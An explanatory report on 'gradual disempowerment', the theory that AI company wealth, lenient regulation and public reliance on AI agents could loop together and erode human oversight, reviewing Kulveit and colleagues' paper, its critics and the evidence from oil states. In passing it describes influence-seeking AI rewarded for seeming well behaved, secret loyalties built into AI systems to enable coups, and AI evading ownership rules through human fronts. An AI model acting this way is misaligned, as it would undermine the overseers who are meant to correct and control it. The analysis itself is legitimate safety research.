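# How Company Power, Government Adoption and Reliance on AI Agents May Together Weaken Human Oversight

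## What the proposed feedback loop is

Some AI risk researchers argue that people could lose the ability to check AI systems, and the companies that run them, without a machine revolt or anyone planning it. In the feedback loop they describe, AI companies grow rich and spend part of their wealth on politics. Governments write lenient rules and buy the companies' products. Offices, firms and households come to depend on those products and forget how to do the work themselves. They then cannot easily refuse, correct or replace the products, so the companies earn more and have more to spend on politics. Researchers call the feared end state gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small steps.

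The proposed feedback loop is a theory of "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions to AI because competitors do so or because they trust the machine, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from "active" loss of control, in which a system turns against its makers. Most public worry about AI concerns the active kind. The theory of passive loss has gained some mainstream recognition, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists gradual, systemic change among the ways loss of control could come about.

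### The terms

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction between steps. For example, a chatbot can explain a tax form, while an agent can also look up the figures, fill in the form and file it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that because agents act on their own, people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm.

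Human oversight is people's ability to understand, correct or stop the actions of an AI system or the organisation running it. A formal right to do so is not enough. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that this requires a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. An official who can stop a system but has no way to notice its mistakes therefore provides very little oversight. Oversight that exists only in policy can even do harm. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) quotes Green's 2022 argument that people cannot perform the checks that policy assigns to them, and that the policy then lends legitimacy to faulty government algorithms.

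In reinforcing feedback, a change sets off effects that lead back to more change in the same direction, as when interest on savings earns interest. In balancing feedback, a change provokes a response that reduces it, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. Whether reinforcing feedback grows without limit depends on the loop gain, which is the share of an initial change that returns after one trip around the loop.

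Regulatory capture occurs when public rules or agencies serve the industry they are meant to govern. The economist George Stigler, who formalised the theory, argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that make capture more likely: fast innovation, an industry that knows far more than its regulators, and resources concentrated in few hands. AI meets all three conditions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses that capture need not involve corruption.

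Supplier lock-in occurs when a customer depends on one supplier because leaving would take too much time or money, or mean losing too much capability. A hospital that would have to close wards for a month to change its records system is locked in, even if its contract allows it to switch.

### Four links, and one invented agency

This report divides the argument into four links so that each can be tested separately. The people who developed the idea do not present it in this order.

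1. Company resources buy political influence.
2. Political influence brings favourable rules and public contracts.
3. Adoption creates dependence and wears down human skill.
4. Dependence makes the companies and their agents harder to check, and adds to the companies' resources.

Suppose a hypothetical benefits agency has 600 caseworkers to decide disability claims and a backlog of eleven months. A hypothetical AI company sells a service in which AI agents read medical files, request missing documents and draft decisions.

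The company has done well in the private market. It donates to several legislators' campaigns, funds a policy institute and hires two former officials. When the legislature drafts a law on automated decisions, legislators call the company's engineers because nobody on their own staff can explain how the systems work. Both the money and the expertise give the company access to legislators, and an outsider would struggle to tell which matters more.

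The resulting law requires a human to approve every decision but does not require suppliers to publish error rates. In the same session, the legislature votes funds to modernise public offices, and the agency spends its share on the company's service.

At this stage, buying the agent service looks like good government because the backlog falls to three weeks. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile of the problem by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, emphasises that the first adopters succeed and that their success pushes others to follow. The argument is much harder to dismiss because it doesn't assume that everyone who buys an agent service is foolish or corrupt.

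The caseworkers used to decide claims. Now an AI system prepares the decisions and they approve its drafts, which is what delegation means here. The agency does not replace staff who retire, and after four years 90 remain, each approving 200 drafts a day. That leaves about two and a half minutes for a medical file. Most drafts are fine, so the approvers come to accept them without enough checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The newest approvers have never decided a claim from scratch, and those who once could are out of practice, which is usually called deskilling. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI systems degrades the capacities that reliable oversight requires. It is a position paper and bases this argument on earlier work on automation.

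Then a patients' charity notices that the agents refuse too many people with one rare illness. The agency cannot establish whether the charity is right, because the people who could have re-decided a sample of claims have left. The company offers to look into it in the next version. A rival supplier would need two years to take over, and training 500 caseworkers would take even longer. When the contract is due for renewal, the company raises its price by a third, and the agency pays. Some of the extra revenue goes into the next round of campaign donations, which starts the loop again.

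A respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, imagined a similar process on a larger scale, in which people delegate more and more to tools from the two leading AI companies, their capacity for critical thought declines, and the owners' de facto influence grows. This is one expert's illustration, not a finding.

The invented agency could have broken out of the loop at several points. Its managers could have kept a team that decides one claim in twenty without the agents, both to stay in practice and to measure the agents' errors. The legislature could have required case files to be in an open format. A newspaper could have reported the charity's complaint, leading to a hearing and then a cancelled contract, which would be an example of balancing feedback. Believers and sceptics therefore disagree mostly about how often, and how strongly,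 such responses occur before they become too expensive.

### Who ends up with the power

The phrase "humans lose control" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify which humans. Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, so one group may control a situation even though another has lost control of it. The benefits agency case could have three quite different outcomes.

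If the company's executives can change how the agents weigh medical evidence without anyone outside the firm noticing, then the company's owners hold the power. Claimants never chose them and the legislature cannot check them, but identifiable people are still making the decisions, and a court could in principle order them to stop.

Suppose instead that a minister wants to cut spending and tells the agents to refuse every doubtful claim. Six hundred caseworkers might have objected, stalled or talked to the press, but the agents apply the instruction overnight. Here officials hold the power and the company is only their supplier. Another example in the expert survey is similar. The three largest AI corporations gather a critical mass of data and sell it to a government, which uses it for surveillance.

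Or suppose refusals rise year after year, and neither the company's engineers nor the agency's managers can explain the rise or reverse it without halting payments to everyone. No person then effectively controls the decisions, including the company's owners, although they still collect the fees. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control in this way, through disruption alone, without an AI gaining it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes such outcomes as systemic risks, which no single actor intended and for which responsibility is spread too widely for ordinary accountability to work.

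Much writing on AI and power blurs these outcomes, which matters because their remedies conflict. Nationalising the company would move power from its owners to officials. Splitting the contract among five suppliers would weaken each owner, but might create a system too complicated for anyone to follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that spreading powerful capabilities widely raises its own doubts about whether anyone can monitor and govern them. One outcome can also turn into another if executives who began by directing their agents end up approving whatever the agents propose.

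### Where the idea came from

The best-known early statement of this feedback loop is *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Its first half argues that trial and error works well for goals that can be measured, such as fewer reported crimes, but badly for what people actually want, such as less crime, and that machine learning widens this gap. In his example, companies pursuing profit drift towards manipulating consumers and "capturing regulators", while human reasoning loses influence over where society is heading.

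The second half is about influence-seeking patterns. Training tries a vast number of behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence has a reason to score well, because good scores lead people to give it more to do. Selection can therefore favour such systems without anyone intending it, and a test for good behaviour will reward a system for seeming well behaved. Early on, these systems gain influence by being useful. Christiano wrote that he did not know how often they would arise. He also described a non-violent outcome in which leaders find that they have nominal authority over automated bureaucracies and armies but no actual control.

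Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale AI risks, removed the need for any influence-seeking system. In their story of a "production web", companies adopt software that assists managers and soon replaces them. Firms that keep people in charge fall behind on price and speed. Automated companies in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing find it quickest to trade with one another, and in time they can sustain themselves with no input from outside. Auditors can make little of their records. Critch and Russell boil the story down to four steps:

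- the technology spreads while it is helping its users;
- competition drives a gradual handover of control;
- people fail to agree on when to slow down;
- the closed web of companies has no remaining incentive to protect human well-being.

They compare the AI industry with the oil and tobacco industries, which people built and then found very hard to regulate, partly because the companies interfered with regulators.

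Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives a philosophical account of the slow route. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, which happens abruptly, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions to economic, political and military systems reinforce one another and weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse. The benefits agency example involves neither a trigger nor a collapse, so the loop overlaps with her hypothesis but is not identical to it. In one of her examples, governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. This should concern anyone who counts on public resistance, because here resistance speeds up the cycle.

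*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on national security, comes closest to describing the second half of the loop. It describes a "self-reinforcing dependence" in which AI-managed operations set the pace and people need still more AI to keep up. People then become entangled with the systems, because switching them off would destroy livelihoods and people no longer have the skills to take over again. Finally, governments cede authority, above all in defence, through a series of "small, apparently sensible decisions".

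In these accounts, competition is the main driver of the handover. Lobbying appears in Christiano's essay as a phrase or two and in Critch and Russell's paper as an analogy. The links about political influence draw on the older theory of regulatory capture. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) connected that theory to the handover by arguing that companies use economic power to shape policy, which brings them more economic power. An obvious objection is that if competition alone is enough to make a benefits agency buy agents, the agency would have bought them without any donations, and limits on political money would change little.

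### What would count as evidence

Each link in the loop needs its own evidence. A record of donations shows spending, but showing influence requires evidence that legislators acted differently because of it. A public contract shows favouritism only if a better or cheaper offer lost, or if the rules favoured the winner. Dependence can be judged by what it would cost an office to leave its supplier and how well its staff can do the work unaided, compared with before. Evidence that dependence weakens oversight would be an error that people failed to find or correct because they relied on the system.

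The loop closes only if agencies' dependence on a company gives it money or leverage that it then uses to gain more political influence. This step is the easiest to assume and the hardest to show. A company might fund its lobbying with investors' money and earn almost nothing from public offices. Its political influence and the agencies' dependence would then both be real, but they would be separate problems rather than a loop.

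*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds a requirement that advocates sometimes skip. An argument that concentrated power would lead to permanent disempowerment must also explain why courts, elections, rival suppliers and the press would fail to check that power.

Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of AI properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on that basis. They excluded passive and delegated routes to loss of control, so their verdict is not evidence for or against the proposed feedback loop.

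If early adopters succeed, an agency that runs smoothly is equally consistent with the feedback loop existing and not existing, so the theory has to be tested against other observations. It would count against the theory if an agency changed supplier within a budget year, if a strict law passed despite the industry's spending against it and stayed in force, or if approvers who had worked with the agents for five years still caught errors that an auditor had planted in their files.

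## The 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud released *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. *Gradual Disempowerment* is the most complete argument that a handover to AI could reinforce itself. A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. The long version contains no experiment, no new data and no estimate of how likely the outcome it describes is. Its value therefore depends on whether the steps in its argument follow from one another and how many of them are assumed without support.

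### The six claims

AI researchers usually call a system "aligned" if it does what its makers or users intend. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to whole societies. In their sense, an economy, a culture or a state is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. They make six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states are fairly well aligned today, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
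2. Two things keep them aligned: deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and the fact that these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both of these weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems influence one another, so trouble in one can worsen trouble in the others.
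6. If they all drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

The authors argue for the middle four at some length. They mostly assume that societies are fairly well aligned today, though they concede in a footnote that they don't mean these systems satisfy everyone or are just. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a long and sympathetic commentary, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that existing institutions are often terrible at giving people what they want, and survive because modern societies have so much to spare. His correction does little to weaken the argument, which only requires that things could get a lot worse.

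"Gradual Disempowerment" also rests on a larger assumption that is not on the list, which is that AI will become cheaper and better than people at almost everything, including decisions, art and companionship. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI might differ from earlier machines because a calculator did the arithmetic but somebody still had to know what to calculate, while AI systems increasingly do both. They do not try to show that full replacement will happen, or when. Their argument is therefore conditional, and it is unclear what follows if AI replaces people only partly. A government that needs a third fewer officials might become a third less responsive, or it might change very little until it needs almost none. The researchers list such thresholds among the questions they cannot yet answer.

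The last claim also takes a bigger step than the others, from "people have less influence" to "people have permanently lost it", and then to possible extinction. "Gradual Disempowerment" describes a route to this outcome in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until markets stop supplying what people need to live. The paper calls this absolute disempowerment. It also describes a milder version, relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich and comfortable while their share of influence shrinks towards nothing. The case for the milder version is much better developed, and human oversight would be largely gone in that version too.

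### Explicit control and the need for people

Explicit control is deliberate action to steer an institution, such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or going to court. Implicit control is the influence people have on an institution, whether or not they intend it, because it cannot function without them.

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply a customer in a rich city without anyone organising the whole process. They do their jobs because someone pays them, and the customer can pay because she also does work that someone wants. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. In most transactions, therefore, people both do the work and buy the product. If AI does the work, the customer no longer earns wages to spend, and what she wants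 stops mattering to whoever decides what to produce.

States depend on people in a similar way. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in 1990 that rulers who needed taxes, workers and soldiers had to give something back, and "Gradual Disempowerment" traces mass schooling and wider voting rights partly to that need. A government that mistreats the families its soldiers come from also risks the army turning on it or standing aside while others do, and an individual soldier or police officer may refuse an order. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces. Clerks and judges use discretion too, which is why the 600 caseworkers of the invented benefits agency could have stalled a minister's harsh instruction.

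The distinction explains how people could lose influence even if elections are still held on schedule. A legislature might keep all its formal powers while its members ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means. Explicit control would remain on paper, but officials would no longer have to take it seriously.

Kulveit and colleagues think that most of today's good behaviour may come from the implicit kind, but they acknowledge that it is hard to recognise because nobody has seen what happens without it. This is a problem for their argument. No modern state has run without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they have to rely on partial cases, mainly countries that depend on oil revenue.

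### Why people would hand over the work

"Gradual Disempowerment" names four pressures that would lead companies to adopt AI even if many of the people involved disliked the result. The first is competition, which also drives the handover to AI in Critch and Russell's "production web" scenario.

AI systems are also easier to scale than a human workforce. Each experienced caseworker takes years to train, but a company can copy a working AI system for the price of the computing power, run it all night, and update every copy at once. Investors therefore prefer businesses that can grow without hiring.

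Gaps in regulation give employers a further reason to choose AI over human workers. An employer must pay a human clerk at least the minimum wage, provide safe conditions and make social contributions, while software carries few equivalent costs. "Gradual Disempowerment", published in January 2025, said that AI operated in a "regulatory vacuum". That was too strong, since data protection and liability law already applied to AI, but the narrower comparison with labour law is more accurate.

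The remaining pressure, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, is the least familiar and can operate before the machines work well. Suppose a hospital expects software to read X-rays within five years and stops paying to train radiologists. A student who expects the same picks another career. Five years later the software is mediocre, but there are too few radiologists to do without it, so the hospital buys it anyway, and the forecast comes true partly because people acted on it. This matters for the dependence link of the loop because skills could disappear through expectation alone, without anyone growing lazy or trusting a machine too much.

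Governments face similar pressures to adopt AI because they fear falling behind rival states and want cheaper administration. They may also like that AI systems, if they work as intended, don't take bribes, build up a following or refuse instructions on grounds of conscience. A contract that saves a government money can therefore also reduce people's implicit control over the state.

These pressures are plausible, and "Gradual Disempowerment" supports them mainly with earlier books and articles about business and public administration. It does not measure the pressures or weigh them against ordinary reasons for delay, such as unreliable products, old computer systems and fear of lawsuits.

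### Why institutions might fail to correct one another

The fifth section of the paper contains most of the feedback argument and is about why checks and balances between institutions might fail. Governments regulate companies, public opinion restrains governments, and customers can ruin a business, so if one institution goes wrong, the others should correct it.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that influence between institutions can serve any end. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to shape government policy and public attitudes, and health campaigners used the same channels against it. An appendix to the paper lists six such channels, one in each direction between each pair of economy, culture and state. Some of them involve no manipulation. A politician may protect an industry because her district's prosperity depends on it, even if the industry gives her no money.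 A register of campaign donations would not show this influence. Kulveit and colleagues also note that companies with heavy investments in advanced AI own most of the largest social media sites.

So far, though, the argument shows only that institutions can influence each other for better or worse, which is no reason to expect that most of this influence will be harmful. The same appendix mentions that a new cultural stigma can cripple an industry's ability to recruit talented staff, and tobacco companies did eventually face advertising bans, heavy taxes and a collapse in the respectability of smoking. If institutions start out fairly well aligned, as the first of the six claims holds, they could keep each other that way.

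"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that the same incentives act on companies, governments and individuals. AI companies gain from opposing some kinds of regulation. Governments compete over AI research because they expect it to bring wealth and military strength. Some people who have intense relationships with AI companions want the stigma to go away. These groups don't have to coordinate. A check works when the people doing the checking want something different from the people they check, but a finance minister who expects AI companies to supply next year's growth may want much the same things as those companies.

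This step turns neutral channels into reinforcing feedback, and "Gradual Disempowerment" supports it with a few short examples. The paper also treats the state as a single thing, but real governments contain labour ministries, competition authorities, courts and opposition parties, some of which gain by attacking the companies that the finance minister is courting. The claim that automation will eventually tempt all of them may be correct, but the paper does not show that it will tempt them equally or at the same time, and such differences can be enough to preserve a check.

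Kulveit and colleagues argue that when one institution tries to correct another, the burden can shift to the institution making the correction. Their main example is redistribution, the remedy most people suggest first when they hear that AI might take everyone's job.

Before automation, a household has some leverage over its employer, shops and the treasury because they need its labour, custom and taxes. If AI replaces most paid work, the household loses its wages. The government could then tax the AI companies and pay every household an income. Shops would need the household's custom again, so the remedy would work in that respect.

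The treasury now collects its revenue from a handful of companies, so it no longer depends on millions of people being healthy, educated and willing to pay. Officials have less reason to listen to a household that lives on government payments, and they have gained power over it because they can cut those payments or attach conditions to them. The household's job used to give it some protection when the government behaved badly, and the government gave it some protection when its employer did. Now it relies on the government alone, which may be fine while elections and courts work but leaves it with nothing to fall back on if they stop working.

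"Gradual Disempowerment" applies the same reasoning to culture, where each remedy also relies more on an institution that is itself under pressure. People might ask the government to protect them from manipulative AI content, but then officials would decide what citizens may see and publish. Reformers might instead give voters more direct power over the government, but then policy would be more exposed to whatever shapes voters' opinions, including AI-made media.

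The paper makes a persuasive case that redistribution would make everything depend on the government staying responsive, though it doesn't show that redistribution would fail. Its reason for expecting governments to become less responsive is the supposed link between paying taxes and having a say. Zvi, who otherwise agrees with the paper, doubts that this link is crucial. Retired people in rich democracies receive more from the treasury than they pay in, yet politicians still court them. In Zvi's view, ordinary people have leverage because they can strike or rebel, and because those in power need them to do the work. This could help explain pensioners' influence too, since they live among relatives who still work and serve in the army. On that view, automation would still shift the burden onto the government's responsiveness, but tax receipts are the wrong thing to watch.

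The section does not estimate how strong any of these effects are. A resilient government might handle the extra burden easily. The loop gain would then be well below one, and the process would fade out. Later writers have tried to settle such questions with formal models.

### Loyal AI advisers

Critics often complain that Kulveit and colleagues neglect organised resistance. Other objections concern the mechanism of disempowerment itself, and one of them starts from a scenario in which AI turns out well.

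Suppose everyone has an AI adviser that is honest, loyal and cleverer than any human expert. A voter asks hers whether a new law on automated offices will leave people like her powerless in twenty years. The adviser replies that it will, explains how, and suggests what she can do about it. Gradual disempowerment through small, unnoticed steps then looks far less likely, because the advisers would notice the steps and warn people.

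In his critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson goes further. He argues that human decision-makers are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI could do better on every count. Handing over decisions might then increase people's effective control over events, and refusing to do so could be a grave mistake. Davidson also asks why people couldn't respond to the problems as they emerge.

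The usual reply is that a warning does not stop competition. Duvenaud told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that even if your personal AI is perfectly aligned with you, ordinary competition still pushes everyone towards a result that nobody wanted. Suppose an adviser warns a factory owner that if every owner dismisses their workers, ordinary people's bargaining power will be permanently weakened. If a rival dismisses her workers anyway and undercuts his prices, a loyal adviser might well tell him to do the same.

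Institutions may also have too little time to respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological change into a decade, while people and institutions would still work at about their old speed. At ten times the pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Good AI advisers would help, but people would still have to read the advice, argue about it and pass laws. Some measures may be feasible only before those advisers exist, such as agreements to share power after very capable AI arrives.

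Duvenaud expects people to rely on AI advisers even though they know the systems are biased, much as they use Wikipedia on politically charged topics, because almost nobody has a better option.

Even with these replies, part of the objection holds. Good advisers would make it much harder for a society to drift into disempowerment without noticing. They would help less in a race that everyone can see but nobody can leave without losing out, unless they also helped people to strike bargains and enforce them. The two sides disagree about whether advisers could do that, and neither has evidence. Kulveit and colleagues leave room for the idea, since their proposed remedies include AI delegates that argue for people's interests. An adviser might have told the patients' charity within an hour that the benefits agency's refusals were wrong, but the agency would still have had nobody left who could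 decide the claims again.

### Power for a few people

Other critics accept that most people could lose influence but expect other people to gain it. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing a country by force has always required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, officials and engineers, who could refuse. AI systems that can do their work remove that obstacle. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three routes to seizing power. Leaders could commission systems that are openly loyal to them alone. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that an army or a government then adopts, or a small group inside a company or a state could keep the most capable systems to itself.

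This is very close to what Kulveit and colleagues say about armies and police. Both papers start from the fact that those in power will need fewer human helpers, but they differ about who is in charge afterwards. In his critique of gradual disempowerment, Davidson guesses that extreme concentration of power, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is about ten times as likely as gradual disempowerment that involves neither. That figure is a personal judgement not based on a model, but the reasoning is easy to follow. Wiblin put the economic part of that reasoning to Duvenaud: if people own and operate all the AIs, they receive the profits, so humanity as a whole loses no income.

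Zvi thinks the paper needs a seventh claim to answer this, which is that owners will increasingly set their AI systems to act on their own, because owners who keep intervening will lose to those who don't. He accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of misreading the paper by assuming that people will own every AI system and therefore control it. Kulveit and colleagues take a historical parallel from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. The English landed aristocracy held an extremely strong position before the industrial revolution, but owning land did not stop it from losing power to entrepreneurs when a new source of wealth grew much faster.

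The aristocracy lost power to other people, so the parallel shows that owners can lose power, but it equally supports the view that power will move from many people to a few. For everyone to lose power, owners and rulers must also lose control of their own systems. Kulveit and colleagues defend that step mostly by saying that AI work will be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. Of the steps they predict after AI replaces human labour, this one has the least support. Ordinary people's loss of influence requires fewer assumptions, so an outcome in which company owners or officials keep control is easier to defend.

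### What the record of oil states shows

One objection is that a government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes might look after them anyway. This is the only objection that can be tested against much data, because some governments already live mostly on money that their citizens do not produce. Political scientists call these rentier states, where "rent" means income from owning something scarce, usually oil. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as an example of what happens when a state depends less on its people.

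The political scientist Michael Ross tested the idea in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. States that relied more on oil exports were more authoritarian, both inside and outside the Middle East, even after he allowed for other differences between them. Reliance on other mineral exports was also associated with authoritarian rule, but reliance on other commodities was not. Ross found tentative support for three explanations: oil money lets rulers keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people demand less of them; it pays for security forces; and it produces growth without the changes in education and work that tend to bring democracy.

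A well-known weakness of comparing countries is that something in a country's past may have made it both authoritarian and dependent on oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They built much longer historical series and tested whether each country became less democratic as its reliance on oil and minerals grew. Countries generally did not, and in many of their tests, greater reliance went with more democracy.

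Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), which reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data. They argued that the long series combined two eras. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments in the producing countries then nationalised the industry and took the profit themselves. Andersen and Ross found that from about 1980, oil wealth did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies.

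If they are right, what matters is who collects the money. None of these three studies is about AI, but this has an awkward implication for it. As long as AI profits stay with private companies, governments still need taxpayers, and the danger comes more from the companies. If a government takes most of the profits to share them out, it becomes more like the oil states after nationalisation. This fits the burden-shifting argument rather well.

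The evidence is also narrower than people sometimes suggest, because Andersen and Ross found that oil helps dictatorships last, not that it destroys established democracies. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and it remains one. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti similarly found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

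In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, Drago and Laine (2025) apply the oil analogy directly to AI. They argue that governments and companies invest in people because people bring in money and because people can threaten their hold on power. AI that replaces labour removes the first reason. A government that earns its revenue from AI companies gains nothing by funding schools, just as a ruler with an oil field gains nothing from a population able to pay tax. Duvenaud reviewed early drafts, so the essays' agreement with *Gradual Disempowerment* is not independent confirmation.

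*The Intelligence Curse* cites a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that makes the outcome look less settled than the title suggests. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly over 8,000 dollars. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and one autocrat then ruled each country for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 over the same years. The president's small circle there kept the money. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which pushed some rulers to build welfare states.

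Drago and Laine expect people to lose the ability to win lasting concessions by threatening revolt. Rulers can withdraw concessions they have made, and AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless. Drago and Laine would therefore rely on strong democratic institutions, or on an economy in which people's work still matters.

"Gradual Disempowerment" also proposes a warning sign, that a government's revenue starts to look like that of a state dependent on natural resources. By the paper's own figures, this is a poor guide. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and has a sovereign wealth fund worth over $300,000 per citizen. The Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its state revenue from mining, and an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Since the revenue shares are so similar, the quality of institutions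 must explain much of the difference in outcomes.

So the objection survives in part. Governments that depend less on taxpayers can neglect them more easily, but whether they do seems to depend more on the institutions built beforehand than on the money. Two differences between oil and AI limit what else the comparison can show. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to invest in their people for later, but AI does not. Every oil state has also still needed human soldiers, police and officials. Drago and Laine conclude from this that the AI version of the curse would be stronger, and they may be right. But the record of oil states only shows what happens when governments need people less for taxes, not what happens when they also stop needing them for everything else.

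### Indicators, and the lack of a plan

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure disempowerment while it is still small. For the economy, they suggest tracking the share of national income that goes to AI, as a category separate from labour and capital. They would also count the major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the money those systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest tracking the share of popular content created by people rather than AI systems, and how common and deep relationships with AI have become. For politics, they would track the role of AI in courts, policy-making and security forces, whether democratic procedures still change outcomes, and how complicated legislation is, since complicated laws are harder for people to follow.

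"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes monitoring AI's part in activities that turn one kind of power into another, such as lobbying and financial regulation. This proposal is directly relevant to the feedback loop. Most of the other indicators measure how much people use AI, not how much control they have lost. For example, a company might let AI make thousands of purchases a day under limits that its managers understand and can change. Laws can also grow more complicated for reasons unrelated to AI. The paper includes this difficulty among its open questions, asking how to distinguish AI that extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence.

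Zvi asks what anyone would do if measurements showed a problem. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI systems owning assets, and cultural norms against excessive autonomy. Zvi expects AI systems to get round ownership rules by paying people to act as fronts, and doubts that human supervisors would help much if they don't understand the decisions and know they may lose their jobs for slowing things down. Kulveit and colleagues also expect such restrictions to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs, the stronger the temptation to evade it, and if only some countries adopt it, the most powerful economies may end up being those in which people have the least influence.

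They place more hope in better democratic procedures, AI outputs that people can understand, and research into how a whole society of people and AI systems could stay aligned with human interests. They present these as directions for research rather than a solution. They write in their executive summary that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, and the lay summary of *Position* repeats the sentence. They nevertheless believe it is still possible to intervene. Duvenaud has called gradual disempowerment "much less shovel-ready" as a discipline than work on AI systems that might turn on their makers.

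## Mathematical models of the loop

A small change in AI companies' wealth could fade out or keep growing, depending on the loop gain, which is the strengths of the four links multiplied together. Showing that each link is plausible is therefore not enough to tell which will happen.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1% rise in AI companies' resources raises their political influence by 0.5%. A 1% rise in influence then raises adoption by public offices by 1.2%, through lenient rules and contracts. A 1% rise in adoption raises dependence by 0.8%, and a 1% rise in dependence raises the companies' resources by 1.5%. The loop gain is then 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.72.

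Suppose an investment boom raises the companies' resources by 10%. The first trip around the loop adds another 7.2%, the second 5.2% and the third 3.7%. The additions keep shrinking, so the total increase levels off at 10 ÷ (1 − 0.72), or about 36%, leaving the companies much richer and the offices more dependent.

If the third link were 1.2 instead of 0.8, the loop gain would be 1.08. The 10% push would come back as 10.8%, then as 11.7%, and keep growing without limit. The speed of that growth depends on how long each trip around the loop takes. At a gain of 1.08, the returning change needs nine trips to double, so if each trip takes four years, people have 36 years to respond before it doubles. If hearings, court cases and cancelled contracts offset 30% of every returning change, the gain falls to about 0.76 and the loop fades again.

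Because the strengths multiply, the loop gain is zero if any link has a strength of zero. Small errors also multiply, so if each of the four original numbers were 10% higher, the loop gain would be 1.05 instead of 0.72. Estimates of the links would therefore have to be very precise to show whether a real loop's gain is above or below one. The strengths can also change as the loop continues, since a company's hundredth lobbyist probably achieves less than its first.

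Three models each describe part of this loop. Two are about money and political power and predate the current AI industry, while the third is about delegation and human skill.

### Firms that turn market power into political power

*Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (Zingales, 2017) describes a "Medici vicious circle", named after the family that ruled Florence, in which firms use money to gain political power and political power to make more money. Zingales argues, without equations, that market power (roughly, the ability to charge more than a competitive market would allow) drives the circle by increasing both a firm's ability to influence politics and its need to do so.

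A firm's ability to influence politics comes partly from promises. Where bribery is illegal and rare, a firm can let officials hope for a well-paid job later, but this works only if they expect the firm to survive. Zingales gives the example of the 2008 financial crisis, when Citigroup might have collapsed and its offers were worth less than JPMorgan's. A dominant firm can therefore have influence before it spends anything. The need for influence comes from fear, because a firm that earns a lot from a protected position has a lot to lose from a hostile law.

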